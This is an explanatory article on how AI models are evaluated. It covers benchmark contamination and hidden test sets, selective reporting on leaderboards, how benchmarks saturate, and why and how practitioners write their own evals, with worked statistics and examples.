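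Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. One of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI apologised and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's result but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out set, which was still in development.

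The economist Paul Romer objects in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that under this plan OpenAI would still get the 50 held-out problems and lack only the solutions. He is right that this is a weak safeguard, because a developer that knows the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones.

Epoch AI later added a harder set called Tier 4. OpenAI has 28 of its 48 problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20 completely. The results of two OpenAI models come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

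| Model | Set | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs, solved at least once) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If the models had memorised solutions, they should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. On Tier 4, both did worse on those problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on them in Tiers 1–3, but with only 53 problems held out, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. So there is no good evidence that OpenAI misused its access, though the comparison could easily miss an unfair advantage of a few points.

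Even the 20 withheld problems are not perfectly secret. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on them through OpenAI's web app and API, so OpenAI's servers received the questions.

OpenAI's access to the problems also didn't keep it ahead on FrontierMath. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

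Even so, readers of the o3 announcement needed to know who had paid for the test, who owned the questions and who could see them. The holder of any hidden benchmark should publish that information with the first score.

### Designs between public and secret

FrontierMath makes a common compromise by publishing 12 of the 338 problems in its current version and keeping the rest secret. The sample lets readers judge the style and difficulty of the questions, but 12 problems are too few to estimate how many errors the rest contain or to find out whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones.

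Another approach is to replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench does, so that many of them are newer than a model's training data. This makes contamination less likely, but it also makes scores harder to compare. If one model scores 70% on the January questions and another scores 75% on the June questions, the June questions may be easier. To compare the models, someone has to rerun the older one on the June questions or keep some questions in both sets to link the scores. People also have to keep writing good questions.

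A third party can also hold the test. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outside experts supply unpublished data and developers submit models. NIST tests every model on the same data with the same metrics and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The evaluation period began in August.

The first three tests all use images. One has 641 test cases on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. NIST posts the results of every system submitted, along with the name of the organisation behind it, so a developer can't hide a bad score.

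AITE addresses several weaknesses of a hidden benchmark. NIST doesn't sell models, and it promises to protect the data and the models as controlled government information. But outsiders still can't check the answer keys, and questions could leak to a developer that runs its own model.

It is too early to say how well AITE works. It started with results from one example model, and its first phase will accept very few others. NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. The long-term plan is for hundreds of tests.

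A more radical solution is to ask questions that nobody has answered. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 maths problems that were still open in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. There were no solutions to leak when the benchmark began. This works in mathematics because people can check a proof without knowing it beforehand. It wouldn't help the contract company, which needs to know what is wrong with a contract before it can grade a review.

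### Publishing the best of many attempts

A leaderboard can mislead even if no questions leak, because a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of that year. They found no private variants from academic labs.

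To see how this helps, suppose a developer enters N identical models. Votes are noisy, so the models get slightly different scores, and the best score is higher than the true one by about

gain = c × standard error

where c is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.9 for 20 models, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, its standard error is about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points too good.

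Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

LMArena correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only its best result takes advantage of that noise, so the reply doesn't settle the matter.

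LMArena's other objection is stronger. *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the gain of about 100 points in an earlier version of the simulation depended on how much the variants were assumed to differ. LMArena's own simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, gave a gain of only about 11 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead should win 51.6% of votes, excluding ties, compared with 57% for a 50-point lead.

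The two sides are partly measuring different things. If the variants are identical, the whole gain comes from luck and disappears as new votes come in. If some variants are better than others, part of the gain is real, and LMArena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

This is reasonable if the variant voters prefer is also the most useful, but they may prefer it only for its style. Meta's top-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, not the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). New votes would correct a lucky score but not a preference for a particular style.

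Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their study grew out of Cohere's experience on the leaderboard. LMArena says that any developer can test several variants and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

The rules have changed since then, but they still allow private testing. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several anonymous variants and gives the results only to them. If one of these models is later released, its score stays "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, which removes most of the luck from the score. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison also asked for the number of variants behind each top score and the scores of the unreleased ones, which the policy doesn't provide.

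Without that number, readers can still ask how many attempts it would take before chance could plausibly explain a published lead. If two models are equally good, a single comparison with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the first. With 27 independent attempts, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Variants of one model aren't independent, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants may be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

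They then checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had made only one attempt. One of the other three leads would no longer be convincing if the developer had made three hidden attempts. So hidden selection matters mainly for the few leads that are large enough to be convincing after a single attempt.

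Private testing can influence such a leaderboard, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that strategic votes, extra entries and carefully chosen prompts can also change models' rankings substantially.

### How quickly benchmarks stop separating the best models

In their study of saturation, Akhtar and colleagues examined whether hiding a test keeps it useful for longer. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and recent results, then added others to cover features such as more languages, for a final set of 60 text-only benchmarks.

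For each benchmark, they compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. The calculation has three steps:

standard error = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are close together relative to the noise, and near 0 when they are far apart. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

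The unusual part is m. In an ordinary standard error, m would be the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions and the largest would otherwise dominate. For a benchmark with 400 questions and top scores of 92% and 88%, this makes a big difference:

| | Default (m = √400) | Full test size (m = 400) |
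|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| R | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Saturation index | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The same scores count as high saturation by default but low saturation if the calculation uses the full test size. The default treats 400 questions as if they gave only as much information as 20 independent ones. That may be true of a test with many near-duplicates, but there is no general reason to assume it.

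Under the study's default method, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Using the full test size could only lower these numbers, and only 18.3% of the benchmarks would stay in the same category out of the study's five. Their ranking by saturation would change much less, with a correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

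The index can also be high when models are well below the top of the scale. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since better models might still score higher. By contrast, the top five models on Math-500, a set of maths problems with an index of 0.92, score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index doesn't distinguish stagnation from reaching the ceiling because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

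When the study considered all the features together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the benchmark in the example had 40,000 questions instead of 400, its index would fall from 0.84 to 0.17 with the same scores. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master large tests.

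Several other features made little difference. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with open-ended answers. Tests in several languages seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also newer. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of a similar age, which is some evidence that careful writing helps.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, that could have been chance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. A simple count of saturated benchmarks therefore couldn't have shown a convincing advantage for secrecy, so the study doesn't support the claim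 that secrecy makes no difference.

The advice is also sensible because models keep getting better even when secrecy stops them from memorising answers. FrontierMath was hidden, and the best score still went from under 2% to 87% in about a year and a half, although the corrections of June 2026 may account for part of the rise. Adding new questions doesn't prevent this either. LiveCodeBench regularly adds programming problems and still has a saturation index of 0.77.

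### When saturation is good news

If five models all find every bad clause in the contract company's test, and the lawyer confirms that they do the same in new contracts, the company no longer needs to know which is best. It can choose the cheapest and keep the tasks as a regression eval. When a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, saturation near the ceiling may mean that models have learned the job.

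A high score is less reassuring if the test has known faults. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented problems such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. In slides about the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind it, calls saturation on such a benchmark the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that a question about AI's abilities has been settled. The group adds that governments are especially exposed if their rules name a fixed list of benchmarks, since they often can't update the list as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

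The same score can also justify different conclusions about different models. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark has to be validated for each system, because developers may have trained one system heavily for that kind of test and another hardly at all. A score of 98% on GSM8K is better evidence of general skill at school maths if the model was never trained on similar problems.

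New questions of the same kind and difficulty can help show whether a high score reflects ability at the task. A model that scores 98% on the old questions and 97% on the new ones has probably learned to do the task. If it scores 80% on the new ones, it was probably trained on some of the old questions or on others very much like them.

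## Why practitioners tell people to write their own evals

Many people who work with language models advise others to write tests like the contract company's 40 tasks, even though almost nobody outside the company will care how a model scores on them. They give five main reasons, some much better than others. Several of these people also sell evaluation tools or advice.

### Carlini's benchmark

Nicholas Carlini, who later looked into the failures on CORE-Bench, published the best-known personal suite in February 2024. It was a private project he did while working at Google DeepMind. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) describes nearly 100 tests taken from his past conversations with models. When a request depended too much on its context for a program to grade the answer, he wrote a simpler question that kept the essence of the request.

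He mostly wanted models to start a new programming project from a description, change existing code (for example, to make it faster), and answer questions that were hard to look up because he didn't know the right keywords. Existing benchmarks seemed to him more like student homework. His own tests include rewriting a Python function in the faster language C, turning English sentences into database queries, and explaining what a piece of nearly unreadable JavaScript does.

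To make tests quick to write, Carlini invented a small language in which `>>` means "and then do". One of the simplest tests is a single line:

`"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")`

The software sends the text in quotation marks to the model, runs the Python program that comes back, and checks whether the program prints "hello world".

A longer test has the model write a C program that draws the American flag. Carlini had wanted such a program for a possible entry in a contest for unreadable C code. The test has five steps:

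1. The software sends the request to the model, exactly as Carlini would type it.
2. It takes the first block of code from the reply, since the model may add a greeting or an explanation.
3. It compiles and runs the code in a container, which is a closed-off environment that limits the damage bad code can do.
4. It passes the resulting image to a model that can read images and asks which flag it shows.
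5. It passes the test if the answer contains "United States" or "USA".

This grader is loose. It would probably pass a flag with the wrong number of stars, or an answer that mentioned the United States only to rule it out. Carlini accepts such errors. He told the podcast Latent Space that he had inspected his LLM judges' verdicts and found them almost always correct, and that the alternative was not to test these things at all.

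Some tests take several turns. In one, the model has to create a code repository and save a change to it. The software runs each command the model proposes and returns the output, until the job is done or the model has used four commands.

Carlini also left out the careful prompting that benchmark designers often use to get the best from a model. He doesn't tell the model it is an expert or promise it a tip, because he doesn't do that when he has a real question. His scores therefore measure what he gets from a model when he puts little effort into the prompt, which may be well below what the model can do.

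In early 2024, several models could tell that a line of scrambled JavaScript printed the first 20 prime numbers, which surprised him. None recognised a file in uuencode, an old way of storing data as text. Models could only rarely write programs in an assembly language he had just made up. He published every model's output on every test, so readers can check the grading. He doesn't consider the suite a good measure of general ability, and he doesn't want researchers to use it in serious academic work.

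### Public tasks differ from one's own

Carlini mainly argues that a benchmark measures how well a model does the benchmark's tasks, which may not be the user's tasks. He gave Latent Space the example of image recognition, where researchers competed for years to tell hundreds of dog breeds apart in tiny pictures. Nobody urgently needed to do this, but progress on it went along with better models. Such a benchmark was good enough when few people used the models, but it doesn't help someone choose between two chatbots for research code.

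The programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) makes the same point about newer tests in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. The coding results at the top of Google's 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro announcement came from programming contests, teaching exercises and bug fixes in existing projects. He considers these a small part of what programmers want from a model.

In *SOYA*, von Csefalvay (2025) writes that a model's skill at Olympiad maths is irrelevant to him if it can't tell a drug's life-threatening side effects from its minor ones. He works with pharmaceutical companies and advises clients on evals, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

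Public scores may be good enough for the contract company. A single general factor explains between half and four fifths of the variation in models' benchmark scores, so the model that leads on public tests will probably also be good at contracts. If this were the only consideration, the company would not need to write its own 40 tasks.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) provide the best evidence on this question in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as their developers released them and then after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. For the second ranking, they fine-tuned every model in the same way on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it on that benchmark. This took 1,464 fine-tuning jobs, one for each pair of model and benchmark.

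They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between language-understanding benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.71 |
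| Agreement between the two maths benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Variation in scores that one factor explains | 69% | 85% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.51 means that two benchmarks rank roughly a quarter of all model pairs in opposite orders. Equal fine-tuning halved that to 13% and raised agreement for 95% of benchmark pairs. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from what developers had trained each model on, and less from deep differences in what the models can learn.

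Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune models equally by default. They also consider the objection that people could simply use whichever benchmark is closest to their own work, and give three replies:

- Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing still disagree. Even the two maths tests put about 22% of model pairs in opposite orders.
- No benchmark matches a real use perfectly, so everyone has to hope that a ranking carries over.
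- People usually fine-tune a model for their own purpose, which makes its scores as released irrelevant.

The third reply doesn't apply to the contract company, or to Carlini typing a question into a chatbot, because they use models as released. If one developer trained its model on thousands of contracts, the company benefits from that training, and fine-tuning all the models equally would hide that advantage. Equal fine-tuning is better for finding out which model has the most potential, but the company wants to know which one to use now.

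For such a user, the first reply is actually a reason to write their own tests. If two public maths benchmarks give such different results for models as released, a public law benchmark is an uncertain guide to how well a model will handle one company's supplier contracts. The second reply applies to personal tests too, because next year's contracts will differ from last year's, but they will probably be more like last year's contracts than like a public benchmark.

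The models in this study all had fewer than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the figures may be different for today's leading models. Some of the disagreement is also due to chance, because models with similar scores can swap ranks when a few answers change. But the study included models as old as GPT-2, and such a wide range of ages makes benchmarks seem to agree more.

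Public scores are therefore good enough for making a shortlist, and a personal suite is most useful for choosing from it.

### Whether a private test is harder to train for

Carlini's second argument is that a developer who wants a high score on a popular benchmark can find similar data and train on it. Few people know about a personal test, so its owner can be fairly sure that nobody has done this.

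This is true of the particular questions but not of the type of task. Developers train heavily on programming, so they have prepared their models for many of Carlini's tests without seeing them. He wouldn't mind, because that training also helps with his real questions.

He doesn't mind if a model has memorised the answers. "I just want the right answer," he writes. One of his tests asks which special method Python uses for the symbol `~`. An answer the model picked up from a forum is as useful to him as one it worked out.

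That reasoning holds only if Carlini's future questions are as likely to be in the training data as his test questions. He put the tests on GitHub, which makes them more likely to be there. A model trained on that page could pass all 100 tests and still fail his next 100 questions as often as before. Anyone else who doesn't mind memorisation should probably keep their tests private.

But when an eval is private, nobody else can check the results. This hardly matters to the contract company, which only has to convince itself, but it is a problem for Yang's suggestion that people post the results of their personal benchmarks when they argue about new models online. If the tasks are secret, readers have to trust the grading of whoever wrote them, and grading is often wrong even in benchmarks that many people have checked.

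### Having to define a good answer

Von Csefalvay gives a different reason for writing evals, one that would apply even if public benchmarks were perfect. Before his clients look at any model, he has them answer five questions: which three tasks the model will do most often, what failure looks like for each and what it would cost, what their data looks like, how much time and money they can spend, and what would be good enough.

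The contract company had to answer questions like these before it could write any tasks, and its lawyer can use the answers even if the company never buys a model.

People often discover what they want only when they have to mark real answers, so discussing their requirements and writing them down may not be enough. In *Why Custom Evals Matter for Production LLMs*, Olson describes an app that helps young children learn the sounds of letters. His team knew that it got some sounds wrong, but not which ones. They collected more than 500 recordings from noisy classrooms and labelled each with the correct sound and whether the model had got it right. The model often confused "m" with "n", which sound alike. It also missed sounds like "k" and "p", because the microphones filtered them out as background noise. The team fixed the second problem by buying better headsets, without changing the model.

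A public speech benchmark couldn't have revealed a fault in the school's microphones. This is a strong example, but Olson has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Goodeye Labs, and ends the article by recommending the company's work on evaluation tools.

Von Csefalvay warns that a poor custom eval can be worse than a generic benchmark because it gives people false confidence, and that few companies employ anyone who knows how to write a good one. He recommends YourBench, a tool from the AI company Hugging Face that generates tests from a user's own documents at very low cost. This recommendation is in tension with his other advice, because if much of the benefit comes from working out what a good answer is, a company that lets a program write all the questions and answers will miss most of it.

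### Deciding quickly about a new model

Developers release models so often that testing each one by hand is tiring. Willison (2025), in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, counted 30 significant releases in six months. Goyal (2025), in *Five Hard-Earned Lessons About Evals*, proposes that a team's evals should let it adopt a new model in its product within 24 hours, and gives the software company Notion as an example. Goyal founded Braintrust, which sells evaluation software. Anthropic, which sells models that teams might switch to, similarly claims that evals let them switch in days instead of weeks.

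Olson's team, by contrast, decided against switching models. When OpenAI released a new audio model and claimed improvements, the team ran it on the classroom recordings. The new model was better on some sounds and worse on others, and the overall gain didn't justify the cost and risk.

The argument's weak point is the small number of tasks. Olson doesn't publish his results, but 500 recordings spread evenly over 40 sounds would leave only about 12 per sound. With so few, even a model that was equally good on every sound would score better on some than others by chance. His decision was still sensible, because the team already had a model that worked reasonably well and needed much less evidence to keep it than to replace it.

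Most people who don't write evals try a few questions and go by their impression, which Carlini calls "vibes-based". He answers the complaint about small samples by saying that 100 questions are much better than five. He is right, because a model that passes four out of five could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 38% to 96%, while the margin for 80 out of 100 is about 8 points either way. That is still too wide to separate two good models.

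The danger grows if someone tests every release and always switches to the highest scorer, because luck inflates the best of many scores, as it does on Chatbot Arena. If 30 models would each pass 80% of the contract company's work in the long run, the best could still score around 93% on the 40 tasks. The company should therefore test the top scorer on new contracts before switching.

### Habits and upkeep

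A personal suite also reflects its author's habits. Carlini built his from requests he had already thought worth making. In early 2024 these were often for short programs, since models couldn't reliably do much more. A suite like that can't show that a new model can do a kind of work the author never thought to give it.

This has already happened with programming. Willison wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that coding agents became good enough for everyday work around November 2025. Before then, Yang had noticed that most of his own requests were for changes to existing projects, which don't fit well into tests with one prompt and one short program. Carlini told Latent Space that long conversations were far less common in his suite than in his real use of models, because long conversations are harder to grade.

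How people collect tasks can also favour one model over another. Yang adds a task only when a leading model has failed it. This keeps the tasks difficult, but it is unfair to the model that failed. Suppose models A and B each handle 80% of his requests, and he collects the ones that A gets wrong. A starts at 0% on this set. If the two models' failures are unrelated, B will score about 80%, although it is no better than A. Real models share many failures, so the gap would be smaller but still misleading.

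The bias can also go in the other direction. Someone who has used one model for a year has learned to phrase requests in a way that suits it, so tests copied from those conversations may make every competitor look slightly worse. This is a real advantage of the familiar model if that person doesn't intend to change how they write, but for a company with 200 employees, it may just reflect one person's habit.

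People who write their own evals also have to update them as models improve. When Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in February 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that he was having trouble finding tasks that the new models could do and their predecessors couldn't. Yang doesn't mind when his tests become too easy, because it means that models have improved at what he needs, but he has to find harder tasks if he wants to compare the next two models.

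The software also takes work. In July 2026, Willison (2026) released smevals, a tool for running small suites, and described it as his third attempt at the idea in several years. For someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, writing and running evals would take more time than it saves. The contract company signs about 120 contracts a year. If each of its 40 tasks takes an hour to prepare, the company spends a week of work, which is little compared with what a missed liability clause could cost.

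### Telling developers what users need

Yang's last argument is that publishing your own tests helps other people. Developers have long measured their models on contest-style problems, and he thinks this is why models that could pass any job interview at a big technology company still did badly on real projects. If users published tests from their own work, developers would find out what to fix, and people who train small open models would get good examples, which they often lack. He imagines a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks" where programmers could pick problems that resemble their own.

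Carlini had a similar hope. He told Latent Space that if even 0.1% of people wrote a benchmark for themselves, there would be hundreds of new ones. Someone who hadn't written one could then look up the results of people who do similar work.

Such a collection would mostly contain programming tasks, because programmers are the most likely to write tests and code is easy to check. A nurse or a small law firm has the same need to be heard, but can't publish patients' records or clients' contracts. Publishing a test also gives up the protection that made keeping it private attractive. Yang wants developers to pay attention to users' tests, but once they do, a model may score well on a test only because its developers optimized the model for it.

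### The pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison has seen this happen to his own test. Since October 2024, he has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that describes shapes in code, so a model that produces only text can draw with it. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, pelicans can't ride bicycles, and he thought no developer would train a model for something so ridiculous.

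He meant it as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. But for about a year and a half, the models that drew better pelicans were mostly also more useful. The drawings became a regular feature of online discussions about new models, and readers began to suspect that developers were training their models to draw pelicans.

Willison (2025) replied in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a developer who trained for this would get caught. If a model drew a superb pelican on a bicycle, he would try other animals on other vehicles, and a sudden drop in quality would reveal the training. An OpenAI employee had also denied that the company worked on SVG art.

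Three months later, Google advertised better SVG animation in its announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posted a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. Google had evidently noticed the test, but its model could also draw the variations that were supposed to expose cheating.

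In April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on Willison's laptop beat Claude Opus 4.7 on the test. Qwen drew the better pelican, while Opus got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison then tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and preferred Qwen's drawing again. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) doubts that the laptop model is more capable in general and concludes that the quality of a model's pelicans is no longer even loosely linked to its usefulness. He compared only a handful of drawings, so luck may have played a part.

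The flamingo result is some evidence that Alibaba hadn't trained for the pelican in particular. Castillo tested the suspicion much more thoroughly in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026). He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, and had seven models from different developers draw each one three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. An LLM judge rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each picture from 1 to 5.

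Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low ranks don't show whether any developer's models did unusually well on the famous combination, because it may be harder to draw than, for example, a cat on a skateboard. Castillo estimated how difficult each combination was for the models on average, then looked for a developer whose models drew the pelican on a bicycle better than their other drawings would predict. The largest boost was 0.35 points, for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and chance could easily explain it.

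The margins were about 0.6 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest boost. It also compared each developer with the average of all seven, so if all of them had trained for the pelican equally, the combination would have looked easier than it is. A large effect of this kind seems unlikely for a drawing that ranked 42nd, but the method can't rule it out.

Castillo also couldn't detect a developer that had trained its model on SVG drawing in general, because all 48 kinds of picture would improve together. This is the more likely explanation for some of the progress, and it isn't cheating, since people who need SVG drawings get a better model. But the pelican was useful to Willison only because drawing it well happened to correlate with other abilities he cared about more, and training directly on drawing weakens that correlation. Carlini's tests are less exposed to this problem,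 because if a developer trains a model to write faster C code, Carlini gets the faster code he wanted.

Willison still tests models by having them draw pelicans. In October 2026, he wrote that Google was the only developer he knew had worked specifically on SVG (Willison, 2026). Its new Gemini 4 Argon drew excellent pelicans, as he had expected, so he learned little from them about the model's other abilities.

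## How to write and run your own evals

The contract company wrote its first 40 tasks before it had used any model. Someone who already uses one can start from its real outputs instead:

1. Read 20 to 50 real outputs and write down what is wrong with each.
2. Group the problems and count them.
3. Fix the problems that don't need a test, then turn 20 to 50 cases into tasks.
4. Save everything the model had to work with at the start of each case.
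5. Write the cheapest grader that gives the right verdict.
6. Run every task several times on each model.
7. Read the cases on which the models disagree.
8. Decide which model to use.
9. Add and retire tasks as the work changes.

### Reading outputs and sorting the failures

Hamel Husain, a consultant on AI products, calls the first two steps error analysis and considers them the most important part of the work. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt the method from qualitative research. In the first step, open coding, someone who knows the work reads complete records of what the model did and writes free-form notes about anything wrong. If a conversation contains several mistakes, a beginner should note only the first, because it often causes the later ones. In the second step, axial coding, the reviewer groups similar notes into categories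 and counts the notes in each. The reviewer keeps reading records until they stop revealing new kinds of failure.

Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes how this worked at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment rental business. According to the podcast *How I AI*, one renter opened with "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant treated this as a question about special offers, when it should have asked what the renter meant.

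The team put each conversation in a row of a spreadsheet and wrote notes next to it. A language model then proposed categories of problems, and the team counted how often each one came up. Three categories made up more than 60% of the problems: awkward conversation, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. When renters gave dates such as "two weeks from now", the assistant failed 66% of the time. The team wrote tests for these cases and raised the success rate on dates from 33% to 95%. If the team measured the 95% on the conversations it had used to fix the problem, the rate on new ones is probably lower.

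How much to read depends on the purpose. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* (2026) recommends 30 minutes with 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change, and a pool of about 100 for a full list of failures. If a failure affects a share f of all outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random ones is 1 − (1 − f)^n:

| Share of outputs with the failure | 20 outputs | 50 outputs | 100 outputs |
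|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

A reviewer who reads fifty outputs will find most of the common problems but can easily miss a rare one. To find rare failures, the reviewer can search complaints, unusually long conversations and cases where a user had to ask twice. Some outputs should still come from a random sample, because only a random sample shows how common each failure is.

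An AI agent can do part of the reading. In July 2025, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) advised people to review at least 100 records and never to hand the first reading to a model. Husain and Shankar now suggest annotating 30 by hand, then having an agent search the rest for similar failures and checking each one it suggests. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a free set of instructions that coding agents follow to update the categories as the reviewer writes notes. If the agent makes suggestions too early, the reviewer may follow them and miss failures that only someone who knows the work would notice.

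A detailed marking scheme written in advance has the same drawback. People often revise their idea of a good answer as they read more answers, which Shankar calls criteria drift. Phillip Carter worked on a tool that writes database queries at the software company Honeycomb. Husain reports that while reviewing the tool's answers, Carter realised he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently. A reviewer who has finished 50 outputs should therefore check the first ten again. Reviewers also get tired, and can miss as many as half of the defects after looking at hundreds of samples, according to *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*.

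Suppose the contract company has used a model for five months while its lawyer went on reading every page. It has 50 reports, and the lawyer finds a problem with 20 of them:

| Problem | Reports | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm about acceptable wording | 7 | Write tasks |
| Missed conflict or omission | 5 | Write tasks |
| Wrong passage quoted | 3 | Write tasks |
| Report too long to be useful | 4 | Ask for shorter reports in the prompt |
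| Unreadable scan of the contract | 1 | Scan the contract again |

The prompt had no instruction to keep reports short, so the company doesn't need an eval to find out what went wrong. *AI Evals* recommends automated tests for failures that persist after obvious fixes, such as adding that instruction. The reviewer should still write down problems the model didn't cause, such as the bad scan, because they make the product worse too.

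### Turning cases into tasks

The company now has 15 failures that need tasks and 35 other cases. It turns 12 of the failures and 28 of the others into tasks, which is 80% of each group, and sets the remaining ten cases aside to test later changes to the prompt. Each task needs a record that someone else could use a year later:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin | A report from March that missed a liability cap |
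| Starting state | The contract as it was in March, the 12 required terms at that date, the prompt and the settings |
| Pass | The report quotes the cap on page 31 and names the required term |
| Known good answer | The lawyer's corrected report |
| Known bad answer | The model's original report |
| Severity | High |

People often forget to save the starting state. If the supplier later amends the contract, or the company changes its required terms, nobody can recreate the task from memory. The input should also stay as messy as it was. The tidyverse documentation advises people who build a test from support tickets to use the real ones, without correcting spelling or removing irrelevant details.

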